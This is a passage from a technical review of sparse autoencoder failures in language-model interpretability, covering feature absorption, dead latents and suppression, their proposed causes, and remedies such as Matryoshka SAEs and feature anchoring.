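*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found all three in the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the tokens that a letter's latent missed were non-English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber" for the letter B. In the most common type of case, the probe typically recognised 36% of the missed tokens and 97% of those on which the latent fired. The language model itself seems to encode the first letter weakly on these words, so the misses shouldn't be attributed to the SAE.

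In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, a letter's main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens. No other latent carried the letter's direction on the remaining tokens, so the SAEs had no latent for the letter on those tokens. The absorption rate, averaged over the 26 letters, was at most 7.8% in every ReLU SAE, so reading this low recall as severe absorption would have been wrong.

Counting the tokens that the main latents miss is a poor substitute for measuring absorption. The absorption rate correlated at only 0.15 with the share of tokens they missed, but at 0.95 with the share that they missed and another latent took over.

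Researchers can also look for missing latents without labels, by comparing two SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Some latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. For one such latent, the nearest decoder directions in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructed activation vectors considerably worse when the latent fired.

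In the two-feature example, an SAE without a child latent leaves half the squared length of "snake" unexplained, which would stand out in such a comparison. The absorbed SAE leaves nothing unexplained, so the absorption would not show up.

### Comparing encoder and decoder directions

Labels limit the search for absorption to concepts that someone has already thought of. A method that needed only the SAE's weights could check every latent, and in the artificial experiments the weights do differ when there is absorption. Each latent's encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the absorbed SAE, compared with 1 in the correct SAE.

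Low values are too common in real SAEs to be a useful warning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. Public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B have much lower values throughout. Absorption is one possible cause, but an encoder direction may also tilt away from the decoder direction to avoid interference from overlapping features.

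A high cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions doesn't rule out absorption either. Zhang found a median of 0.94 at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, among the latents that responded most often to the word families under study. But the decoder direction of latent 1085, which absorbs the S feature on "short", has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe. If the latent's encoder direction lacked this S component but otherwise matched the decoder direction, the similarity between the two would still be 0.99.

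In a TopK SAE, the parent latent's encoder may show nothing unusual, because the latent can stay silent just by losing to stronger ones.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined tokens on which a specific latent fired but the letter's main latent didn't. At k = 20, the main latent's pre-activation was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. When k was 80 or more, the main latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so it was far from being selected.

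Comparing the inputs that the two directions pick out may be more useful than comparing the angle between them. In the absorbed SAE, projecting the activation vector onto the parent latent's decoder direction gives 1 on both "sun" and "snake", but the latent fires only on "sun". This difference identifies "snake" as the missed word without any labels. In a language model, interference would also produce many such differences, so a researcher would still have to test each candidate, for example by zeroing latents as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

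### Looking for patterns in what fires together

A parent feature is present whenever its child is, so one might search for pairs of latents in which one fires whenever the other does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) measures this relationship by activation coverage, the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires.

Pairs of latents with high coverage were often unrelated. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and so appeared to be the parent of many others. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly on political words. It therefore had perfect coverage of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat".

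To remove such false pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe to predict when the child latent fires. The latent's activity supplies the labels, so nobody has to name the concept. They then keep a pair only if both latents' decoder directions are similar to the probe's direction. This requirement excluded both false pairs.

The result can depend on how the probe works, though. In the two-feature data, the average activation vector on "snake" minus the average on all other inputs has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the parent direction. A probe that separates the same two groups by the widest possible margin points along the child direction alone, so its cosine similarity with the parent direction is zero.

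A more basic problem is that neither high nor low coverage singles out absorption. Coverage is 100% in the correct two-feature SAE and 0% in the absorbed one, so a search for high coverage finds intact hierarchies. A search for low coverage would return almost every pair of latents, because two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in a thousand should fire together on only about one token in a million.

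Coverage is informative once labels show which latent is the parent. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that at an L0 of 40, a letter's first main latent fired on 41% of the tokens that activated a more specific latent. At an L0 of 160, it fired on 91% of them.

The same study built a hierarchy without labels. Each latent's parent was the least active latent that fired on at least 70% of the child's tokens. When the parent fired on fewer than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs were genuine. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN came under one for news media. But 87% of child latents had a parent that fired on more than 10% of all tokens, and only 3% of those pairs were genuine. Almost no absorbing latent appeared under the latent whose feature it carried, so this hierarchy can't reveal absorption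 either.

Zhang's test on families of nouns doesn't require labelling individual latents, but it still needs the families, which come from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The test checks whether a dictionary contains a direction shared by a family, which Zhang distinguishes from whether a latent fires on every member of its concept. It therefore can't find the gaps in a latent's coverage that Chanin and colleagues measure.

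### When are two latents the same feature?

If one SAE separates two features that another has merged, matching latents across the two SAEs might reveal the absorption. Comparing decoder directions isn't enough to match them. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that decoder similarity doesn't show whether two latents fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other.

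*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can vary independently, even when the reconstruction is perfect. For example, if one latent represents a feature at strengths up to 2 and another represents it at strengths above 2, their decoder directions are identical but they never fire together. Conversely, two latents with perpendicular decoder directions can always fire together at the same strength.

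The method compares whole SAEs. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation. An optimal transport plan then moves the weight from one SAE's latents to the other's over the smallest average distance. The distance between two latents is small if they fire on the same inputs at proportional strengths.

For the correct and absorbed two-feature SAEs, the plan is:

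| | Absorbed SAE: parent latent | Absorbed SAE: child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct SAE: parent latent | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Correct SAE: child latent | 0 | 0.167 |

The correct parent latent has a total weight of 0.833, of which 0.167, or 20%, goes to the absorbed child latent. The absorbed parent latent fails to fire on exactly the same share of S words. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, in a simple model like this one, the fraction of weight going to the child always equals the absorbed share of the parent latent's squared activation.

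To use this result, a researcher would need a second SAE that keeps the two features apart, and would need to know which SAE that is. In the other direction, the same plan divides the absorbed child latent's weight equally between the two correct latents. The plan shows that the SAEs organise the activations differently, but not which one matches the language model.

Harmless feature splitting can also look like absorption. If an SAE replaces a parent latent with two narrower ones that carry 80% and 20% of its squared activation, the parent latent's weight divides in the same proportions as under absorption. Decoder directions could help distinguish the two, since the narrower latents share one direction in the simple model of splitting, while an absorbing latent has a mixed direction.

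The proof covers only an isolated pair of features. In a full SAE, all the latents compete for the same weight, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fraction may not keep its meaning. They also show that it can lose its meaning if the objective depends on how latents affect the language model's output. In their counterexample, the parent and child features push the output in opposite directions, so a different assignment minimizes the objective.

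The experiments compared SAEs trained from different random starts and didn't test whether the method finds known cases of absorption. In one pair of SAEs for a tiny language model, each had a latent whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent covers more, but these numbers aren't enough to tell whether the cause is absorption, splitting or something else.

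### Using one latent as a detector

Suppose someone uses the parent latent to flag words that start with S. If that latent is dead, it never fires, and testing a few S words reveals the problem. If only the child latent is dead, the detector still flags every S word, but the SAE has no working detector for "snake". A collapsed code is also easy to spot, because the detector responds to nothing or to everything.

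Suppression mainly affects the choice of threshold. If every activation is a tenth too low, a threshold of 0.95 misses every S word, while 0.5 catches them all.

With absorption, the detector finds 80% of S words and raises no false alarms. Its errors aren't random, though, because it always misses "snake". If it missed each S word independently with a probability of 20%, it would miss only about one in 10 million documents that contain ten S words. But it misses every document in which all ten are "snake". Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the latent's activation on "snake" is exactly zero.

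The detector's recall also depends on how common the absorbed cases are. If "snake" made up half of the S words in a new collection of texts, recall would fall from 80% to 50% without any change in the SAE. On a test set without "snake", recall would be 100%.

In the two-feature example, counting the feature as present when either latent fires restores full recall without false positives. Real absorbing latents are harder to combine. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that the main latent for tokens starting with S missed 682 of them. A single latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of those, but it also fires on "estanding", which doesn't start with S.

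Absorption can also be spread over many latents for individual words or stems. Each then accounts for only about 1% of the main latent's misses, but together they account for 50% to 71%. About half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't start with the letter, so adding these latents to the detector could cause many false alarms.

For a TopK SAE with a small k, the parent latent's pre-activation might be a better measure, since it is often positive even when the latent isn't selected. This was measured only on tokens that start with the letter, so the number of false alarms on other tokens is unknown.

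A detector's recall should be measured separately for each word or subtype, whichever signal it uses, because an average of 80% can mean 100% on "sun" and "silver" and 0% on "snake".

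## Do the failures have a common cause?

An SAE often has several of these failures at once, and a stronger sparsity constraint tends to make more than one of them worse. Three groups of researchers have each proposed a single cause for several failures: poor local optima in training, an unstable sparse code, and the use of one encoder for all inputs. If one of these causes a failure, removing it should eliminate the failure.

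### Poor local optima

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that training has many possible end points, and that the bad ones explain both dead latents and absorption. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error. Sparsity comes from the activation rule, such as TopK, and not from a penalty. They also assume that features are so rare that they almost never occur together, which turns the loss into a sum with one term per feature:

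Σ M_d ‖w_d − D σ(E w_d)‖²

Here w_d is the direction of feature d, and M_d is the probability that it occurs alone times its average squared strength.

Their example has two perpendicular features with M = 1 each, and an SAE with two latents and k = 1. The first latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). The second latent's encoder and decoder directions are both zero.

| Feature present | Activation vector | First latent | Second latent | Reconstruction | Squared error |
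|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (½, ½) | ½ |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (½, ½) | ½ |

The first latent fires for both features, and the second is dead. The loss is 1, while a correct SAE would reach 0, yet every gradient is zero. Moving the first latent's decoder direction slightly towards one feature lowers the error on that feature by as much as it raises the error on the other. The first latent's activation of 1 is already the best for this decoder direction, and the second latent gets no gradient because it never fires.

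A more general theorem in the paper concerns any division of the features among the latents that an encoder can produce and that gives at least one latent several features. According to the theorem, every such division has a state where the loss is positive and training can't reduce it by changing only the encoder or only the decoder.

This is too general, because the example depends on the two features mattering equally. If M is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second, the best decoder direction for the shared latent is (⅔, ⅓). The loss then falls if the latent responds more to the first feature and less to the second, so training turns the latent towards the first. As long as the other latent is dead, the gradient is nonzero in every state where this latent responds to both features.

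Even with equal features, the state is on a plateau in the loss. The shared latent can turn all the way towards one feature while the loss stays at exactly 1, and the second latent can then learn the other feature. Gradient descent may stall on the plateau, but random differences between training batches could also move it along.

For evidence from a real model, Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that resampling dead latents lowered the final loss. This only weakly supports their theory, because making unused latents active should lower the loss regardless of why they died. Resampling also wouldn't fix the failure in their own example. The residual on the first feature is (½, −½), and a latent reset to this direction at length 1 has a pre-activation of only 0.71, so the first latent is still selected over it.

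### Is absorption a bad optimum or a good one?

For absorption, Tang and colleagues consider a parent concept that is present exactly when one of its children is, such as "dog" with four breeds as its children. By their theorem, if an encoder can produce one latent that activates for all four breeds, an encoder can also produce an absorbed pattern, in which one latent activates for three of the breeds and another activates for the fourth, such as "Border Collie".

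The theorem shows that the absorbed pattern is possible, but not that training leads to it. It also doesn't distinguish absorption as a fault, because the children are the features here. The intended "dog" latent, which responds to four of them, is as much a mixture as the latent that responds to three.

Chanin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the toy SAE in which absorption lowers the full training loss. The disagreement matters in practice because a better optimiser should escape absorption if it is a bad local optimum, but should find it more reliably if the loss rewards it.

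Two assumptions produce the difference. Tang and colleagues leave out the sparsity penalty, and without it the correct and absorbed SAEs for "starts with S" and "snake" both have zero loss. They also weight each feature by how often it occurs alone. "Snake" never occurs without "starts with S", so its weight is zero and the loss excludes the inputs where absorption happens. Treating the whole activation vector on "snake" as a single feature would avoid this, but then the absorbed SAE would have learned exactly the right directions, leaving no failure to explain.

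The evidence from Gemma-2-2B fits the sparsity explanation better, since absorption there rises as L0 falls.

Another result in the same paper does apply to absorption. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, many different solutions reconstruct every feature perfectly, and some recover none of the true directions. Reconstruction error can't be used to tell these solutions apart, just as it can't be used to tell the correct and absorbed SAEs apart.

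### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring to narrow down the solutions. They assign a latent to each of some known directions and penalize the squared distance of the latent's encoder and decoder directions from the known one. For artificial data, they take the known directions from the true features. For image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, they use the average embedding of each of 30 ImageNet classes.

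They count a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder direction is above 0.95. On the artificial data, they tested only features that had not served as anchors:

| Data and SAE | Recovered, no anchors | Recovered, anchors | Average best match, no anchors | Average best match, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| Artificial, JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
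| Artificial, TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| Artificial, BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| CLIP, TopK | 0% | 24.1% | 0.517 | 0.851 |

Anchoring helps the other features a little on artificial data. The jump on CLIP is harder to interpret, because average embeddings of similar classes may be close together. A latent anchored to one dog breed could then count as a match for several.

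These experiments don't test the theory closely. The artificial data have 1,000 independent features, each present 1% of the time, so each input contains about ten on average. The theory requires an average of one or fewer. Independent features also have no parent-child relationships, so the benchmark can't show whether anchoring reduces absorption.

A calculation suggests that anchoring would reduce absorption, at least for the anchored feature. Along the path from the correct SAE (δ = 0) to the absorbed one (δ = 1), the parent latent's encoder direction is parent − δ × child. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.05λδ, while an anchor of weight α on the parent latent adds a penalty of αδ². With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the total is lowest at δ = 0.125, compared with δ = 1 without the anchor. Under TopK, a perfectly anchored latent could still be silent because stronger latents take its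 place. In both cases, anchoring requires knowing the parent direction in advance.

### An unstable sparse code

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the problem to the code that an L1 penalty trains the encoder to produce. For a fixed decoder, the penalty and the reconstruction error together define a best code for each activation vector. The encoder must predict this code with one layer, which is difficult when decoder directions are strongly correlated.

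Suppose two latents are active and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of q. If the activation vector moves a small distance ε along the difference between the two directions, the best activation of one latent rises by ε/√(2(1 − q)), and that of the other falls by the same amount. The change is 0.7ε for perpendicular directions, 2.2ε at q = 0.9 and 7.1ε at q = 0.99. When the directions are similar, small errors in the input can therefore become large errors in the code.

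The best encoder direction for a latent also depends on which other latents are active. If the latent is active alone, its encoder direction should match its decoder direction. If a similar latent is active too, the encoder has to subtract what the two have in common. A one-layer encoder has only one direction per latent, so that direction is a compromise between these cases. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, this mismatch is the root cause of dead latents, and resampling and auxiliary losses treat only the symptom.

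Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net SAE, minimises:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ zᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢ²

The squared penalty is meant to stabilise the code. The weights wᵢ are meant to remove the L1 penalty from latents that are truly in use, and so avoid shrinkage. Each weight depends on a running average of the latent's activation:

wᵢ = (reference / average activation of latent i)^γ′

The reference is the mean of these averages over the most active latents, which were the top 5% in the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. In that experiment, γ′ was 0.5 and the weights were limited to between 0.01 and 10.

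With these settings, both parts of the method do less than their description suggests. At λ₂ = 0.0001, the value used for Llama, the squared penalty reduces the sensitivity at q = 0.99 only from 7.1ε to 6.9ε. A latent as active as the reference has a weight of 1 and gets the full L1 penalty. A latent with a hundredth of that activity has a weight of 10, which makes it harder for rare features to keep a latent. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge this risk and start training with equal weights. But they also attribute the better use of latents to a heavier penalty on the most active ones, whereas their formula penalizes less active latents more heavily.

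### The test with correlated directions

The main test used artificial data with 1,024 feature directions in 256 dimensions and 16 features active at a time. Each direction combined an individual part with a component shared by all of them. All the methods worked reasonably well when the directions were uncorrelated. When their average cosine similarity was about 0.9, over 95% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with about 41% of the adaptive elastic net's. With about 32 active latents, TopK explained 55% of the variance and the elastic net 67%.

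No method used an auxiliary loss or resampling. This isolates the effect of the architecture, but TopK therefore ran without AuxK, the auxiliary loss it normally relies on.

The shared component creates a second problem. If feature strengths are positive, it is present on every input, so it acts as a constant offset. With 16 active features of strength 1, the mean activation vector has a length of about 15.2 and the variation around it a size of about 1.26, which gives an outlier severity γ of about 12. The formulas of Simon and colleagues for an untrained SAE then predict almost the same shares of dead latents:

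| SAE | Predicted from the offset alone | Observed after training |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 16 | 96% | 97.7% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 93% | 96.5% |
| Adaptive elastic net, which uses a ReLU | 36% | 41% |

Part of this agreement may be luck, because the strengths of 1 are an assumption and training can both revive and kill latents. The experiment also can't separate the effect of correlated directions from that of an offset, but repeating it with centred activations would separate them.

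On real language models, the results are mixed:

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
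| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The elastic net left fewer latents dead in five of the six comparisons but reconstructed the activations worse in all of them. The theory also doesn't match the comparison very well, because it concerns the instability of the L1 solution, and the method with the most dead latents, TopK, has no L1 penalty.

### The shared encoder

The third proposed cause is amortised inference, the use of one encoder for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference in loss between the encoder's code for an input and the best code available with the same decoder. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an SAE with a one-layer encoder can't close this gap for every input, even when searching separately for each input's code would find the right one.

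Three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, show why. Suppose each latent uses its feature's true direction in both the encoder and the decoder. When the first feature occurs alone at strength 1, the pre-activations are 1, −½ and −½, so the code is correct after the ReLU. When the first two features occur together, each at strength 1, the pre-activations are ½, ½ and −1, so the first two activations are half what they should be. A search would find the right code, because it is the only way to build this vector from positive amounts of at most two directions. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the activations for the pair, but would make a feature that occurs alone appear twice as strong as it is.

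A latent's pre-activation is right in every case only if it stays the same when another feature appears. For this to hold for every pair of features, the encoder needs as many independent directions as there are features. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so it can't hold for every pair.

The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out an encoder that is exactly right for every sparse combination, but doesn't show how large the average error is. O'Neill and colleagues accept that a one-layer encoder can succeed with high probability on typical inputs. The proof also concerns wrong activations, which don't by themselves imply dead latents or absorption.

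In an experiment on GPT-2 small, they trained three kinds of encoder, each with 16,896 latents:

| Encoder | Dead latents | L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 11% | 35.7 | 0.061 |
| With an extra hidden layer | 22% | 31.1 | 0.055 |
| Search for each input | 0% | 18.6 | 0.070 |

If the limits of a one-layer encoder caused dead latents, a more powerful encoder should leave fewer of them. Here it left twice as many, although its latents were easier to interpret. The search had no dead latents, but none could have counted as dead because its activations were never exactly zero. Its L0 of 18.6 ignores values below 0.00001.

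### Refining the code for each input

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, make the broadest claim. They attribute dead latents, dense latents, feature splitting and absorption to the shared encoder, and report that all of these problems tend to lessen when codes depend on it less. Their intervention takes the encoder's code and improves it for each input by repeating this step:

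z ← max(z − η(Dᵀ(Dz − x) + λ), 0)

where η is the step size. Each step moves the code towards a better reconstruction, subtracts a little from every activation because of the L1 penalty, and sets negative values to zero. The decoder stays the same. They also tested a version that solves for the code from scratch.

These figures come from a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes, *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. The splitting score is the gain in F1 from using two latents instead of one to detect a concept.

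| SAE | Source of the code | Normalised squared error | Dead latents | Splitting score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 22.5% |
| TopK, Pythia | Refined per input | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 13.4% |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 92.3% |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Refined per input | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0% |

The improvements are large, but the baselines are unusually poor. A normalised error of 1 usually means an SAE does no better than always outputting the mean, so the TopK encoder on Pythia wasn't working properly. Refinement may have repaired a fault that ordinary SAEs don't have. An absorption rate of 92% is also far above what other studies found on Gemma-2-2B.

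Refinement also changes the sparsity rule, replacing TopK or JumpReLU with an L1 penalty. A parent latent that had a positive pre-activation but was not among the top k can now fire. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the search or the new rule reduced absorption.

The "snake" example suggests that imperfect inference alone doesn't explain all the failures. With the absorbed decoder, the best code for "snake" uses only the child latent, so the parent latent stays inactive even with perfect inference. Learning a new decoder with perfect inference wouldn't help either, because at a small λ the absorbed decoder still has a lower loss than one without absorption.

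Having fewer dense latents isn't necessarily an improvement. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that dense latents often reflect real directions in the language model.

### Locally amortised SAEs

Searching for every code is slow, so Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise, the locally amortised SAE (LocA-SAE). Papernotes describes the procedure:

1. Train an ordinary SAE.
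2. For each latent, scale the activation vectors on which it fires to length 1 and average them. The angular variance is 1 minus the length of this average, so it is high if the latent fires on very different inputs.
3. Sort the latents by angular variance into eight groups, each with its own encoder and its own limit on active latents, for example 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1.
4. Start the group encoders from the original weights and fine-tune them with a shared decoder.

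On Pythia, this left no latents dead and reduced absorption to 5.5%, with a normalised error of 0.427.

These gains probably don't come from less amortisation. In a one-layer encoder, every latent already has its own encoder direction, so dividing the latents among eight one-layer encoders doesn't let the SAE compute anything new. The separate limits do make latents compete only within their group, which could explain why fewer die. High angular variance is also an imperfect sign of a confused latent, since a correct latent for "starts with S" fires on very different words.

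### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated encoder errors from decoder errors using artificial data with known feature directions. They trained detectors for a feature on some combinations of features and tested them on new ones. When they used the true directions and searched for the active features in each input separately, accuracy was about 97%, even with 10,000 features. When they kept a trained SAE's decoder and replaced only its encoder with the same search, recovery of the features hardly improved, because the decoder's directions were wrong and no encoder can compensate for that.

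In the conference proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put more blame on the encoder, describing hybrids that progressively undo amortisation and recover performance on new combinations. The fixed-decoder experiment is the more direct test, and its results point to the decoder.

A shared encoder could still harm the decoder while the two train together. Classical dictionary learning has no shared encoder and instead searches for each sample's code during training. In a test with 100 features, it recovered them almost perfectly from 1,000 samples, and SAEs didn't match it even with more data. But with 5,000 features, the classical method also learned the wrong directions, with an average cosine similarity to the true ones of about 0.25, so removing the shared encoder is not enough to recover the features at larger scales.

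Changing the loss while keeping the shared encoder can also reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) penalises each latent by the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch, which favours using one latent consistently. In the two-feature example, with averages over inputs in place of sums, this penalty is 0.72 for the correct SAE and 0.76 for the absorbed one, whereas the L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed one. Some absorption remains, because the new penalty's minimum of 0.71 lies about a third of the way from the correct SAE to the absorbed one.

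### Which failures each account covers

| Failure | Poor local optima | Unstable sparse code | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from a constant offset | Not needed | Not needed | Gap not needed |
| Death during training | Possible, shown in a toy example | Possible, but the main test has an offset | Mixed evidence |
| Suppression | Not needed for L1 shrinkage | Not needed for L1 shrinkage | Explains some errors from interference |
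| Encoder collapse | Resembles the toy example | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
| Absorption | Possible, but not needed | Not needed | Not needed in the toy example |

A constant offset in the activations kills latents before training has reached an optimum or learned any correlated directions. The encoder is involved, since a search used in its place could first account for the offset and then find a use for other latents. But centring the activations prevents these deaths without changing the encoder, so the amortisation gap isn't the cause.

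L1 shrinkage comes from a soft threshold that is the exact minimum of the loss, so neither a better optimiser nor a search for the best activations for each input would remove the shrinkage. In the example with three features, the encoder's errors are a separate cause of underestimation, but only when features occur together.

No single explanation covers all four failures. It is more useful to separate those that would remain even with perfect training from those that wouldn't. L1 shrinkage and absorption can both lower the loss, so they can persist however well an SAE is trained. Reviving most dead latents would lower the loss further, unless the SAE has more latents than it needs. Collapse can be either kind of failure, because shrinking all activations can lower an L1 loss when the decoder weights are free to grow, while a sudden loss of reconstruction is a failure of training.

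## Does fixing one failure make another worse?

Fixing one failure can make another worse, and the risk is greatest when very few latents are allowed to fire on each input. L0, the average number of active latents per input, affects several failures. Raising it usually leaves fewer latents dead. In an L1-trained SAE, raising L0 means weakening the penalty, which also reduces shrinkage. Absorption usually falls too, though it mostly rose in the BatchTopK SAEs for GPT-2. However, a higher L0 makes the code less sparse and, beyond some point, makes the latents worse.

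### From L1 to TopK

Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes, but it can kill latents through competition. *SynthSAEBench*, published in February 2026, shows latents dying this way on artificial data designed to resemble a language model's activations. The data have 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present on each input. Some features are far more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,884 belong to trees in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so not every feature can have its own.

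L1-trained SAEs had no problem with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as the penalty rose gradually at the start. BatchTopK SAEs, by contrast, had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with AuxK. The L1 SAEs did worse on most other measures, but their decoder directions matched the true features best on data where feature strengths varied widely. The benchmark's main scores don't cover activation strength, so they don't show how much the L1 SAEs shrank activations while keeping their latents alive.

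Latents can compete without many of them dying. In SAEs with 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, *C²R* found only 0.11% dead with TopK and 0.06% with BatchTopK.

Changing the encoder can remove dead latents completely and still make the SAE worse. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, taking whichever best matches the part of the activation vector still unexplained. On *SynthSAEBench*, they never had dead latents and reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance by using the accidental overlaps, but matched the true features less well.

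### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are one of the most effective known remedies for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE computes one code as usual, but the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and the sum covers a list of increasing values of m. For Gemma-2-2B, these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are therefore trained to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can without the others.

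The example with "starts with S" and "snake" shows why this protects general latents. Suppose the first reconstruction uses only the parent latent and the second uses both latents. The second is perfect for both the correct SAE and the absorbed one. In the first, the correct SAE misses only the child direction on "snake", so its average squared error is 0.05. The absorbed SAE's parent latent does not fire on "snake", so this SAE misses the whole activation vector there and its error is 0.10. The nested loss is therefore lower for the correct SAE, while an ordinary TopK loss with k = 2 is zero for both.

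The nested loss is also lower when the general latent comes first. If the child latent came first, the error would be at least 0.20, because the first reconstruction would miss all the other S words.

The protection depends on a boundary between the two latents. If both are among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and the nested loss is the same for the correct SAE and the absorbed one. Drawing the sizes at random for each batch could put a boundary between any two latents, but Bussmann and colleagues found that fixed sizes did slightly better in their tests.

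These were their results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 49% | 5% |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about nine tenths, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. Training also took about 50% longer.

The number of nested reconstructions and their weights control this trade-off. With three instead of five, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption, but it preserved the predictions less well and its latents were harder to explain. Giving the smaller reconstructions less weight also increased absorption somewhat.

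A higher L0 may achieve part of the same reduction without nesting. *C²R* reports an absorption rate of 19% at k = 100, compared with the 49% above at an L0 of 40. Both figures are for BatchTopK SAEs of the same width at the same layer, trained on the text collection The Pile. The two papers trained their SAEs separately, so L0 may not explain the whole difference.

### Nested SAEs with too few active latents

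At an L0 of 15, dead latents rose most steeply in Matryoshka SAEs, although these SAEs had the best latents in the *SynthSAEBench* comparison. Their latents' average F1 score for detecting the true features peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

The researchers take the occasional firing of many "dead" latents as a sign that training had settled in poor local minima. The limit on how many latents can fire may also contribute. Absorption lets one latent represent two features, so preventing it requires more latents to fire. If only 15 can fire on an average input, keeping the general ones active leaves fewer places for the others. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

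The auxiliary loss caused part of the problem. AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct what the whole SAE missed, which can be the wrong target for a latent near the start of a Matryoshka SAE. Suppose the parent latent is dead, and two later latents reconstruct "snake" and the other S words perfectly. The whole SAE has no error on these words, so AuxK provides no training signal for the parent latent. But the first reconstruction doesn't include the later latents, so it misses the entire activation vector on every S word.

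The modified auxiliary loss gives each group of latents its own target:

sₘ ‖(x − x̂ₘ) − êₘ‖²

where êₘ is a reconstruction from dead latents in the group that ends at latent m. The factor sₘ reduces the loss when few latents in that group are dead. In the example, the dead parent latent now learns from the activation vectors of S words. The change helped most at low L0, but some latents still died.

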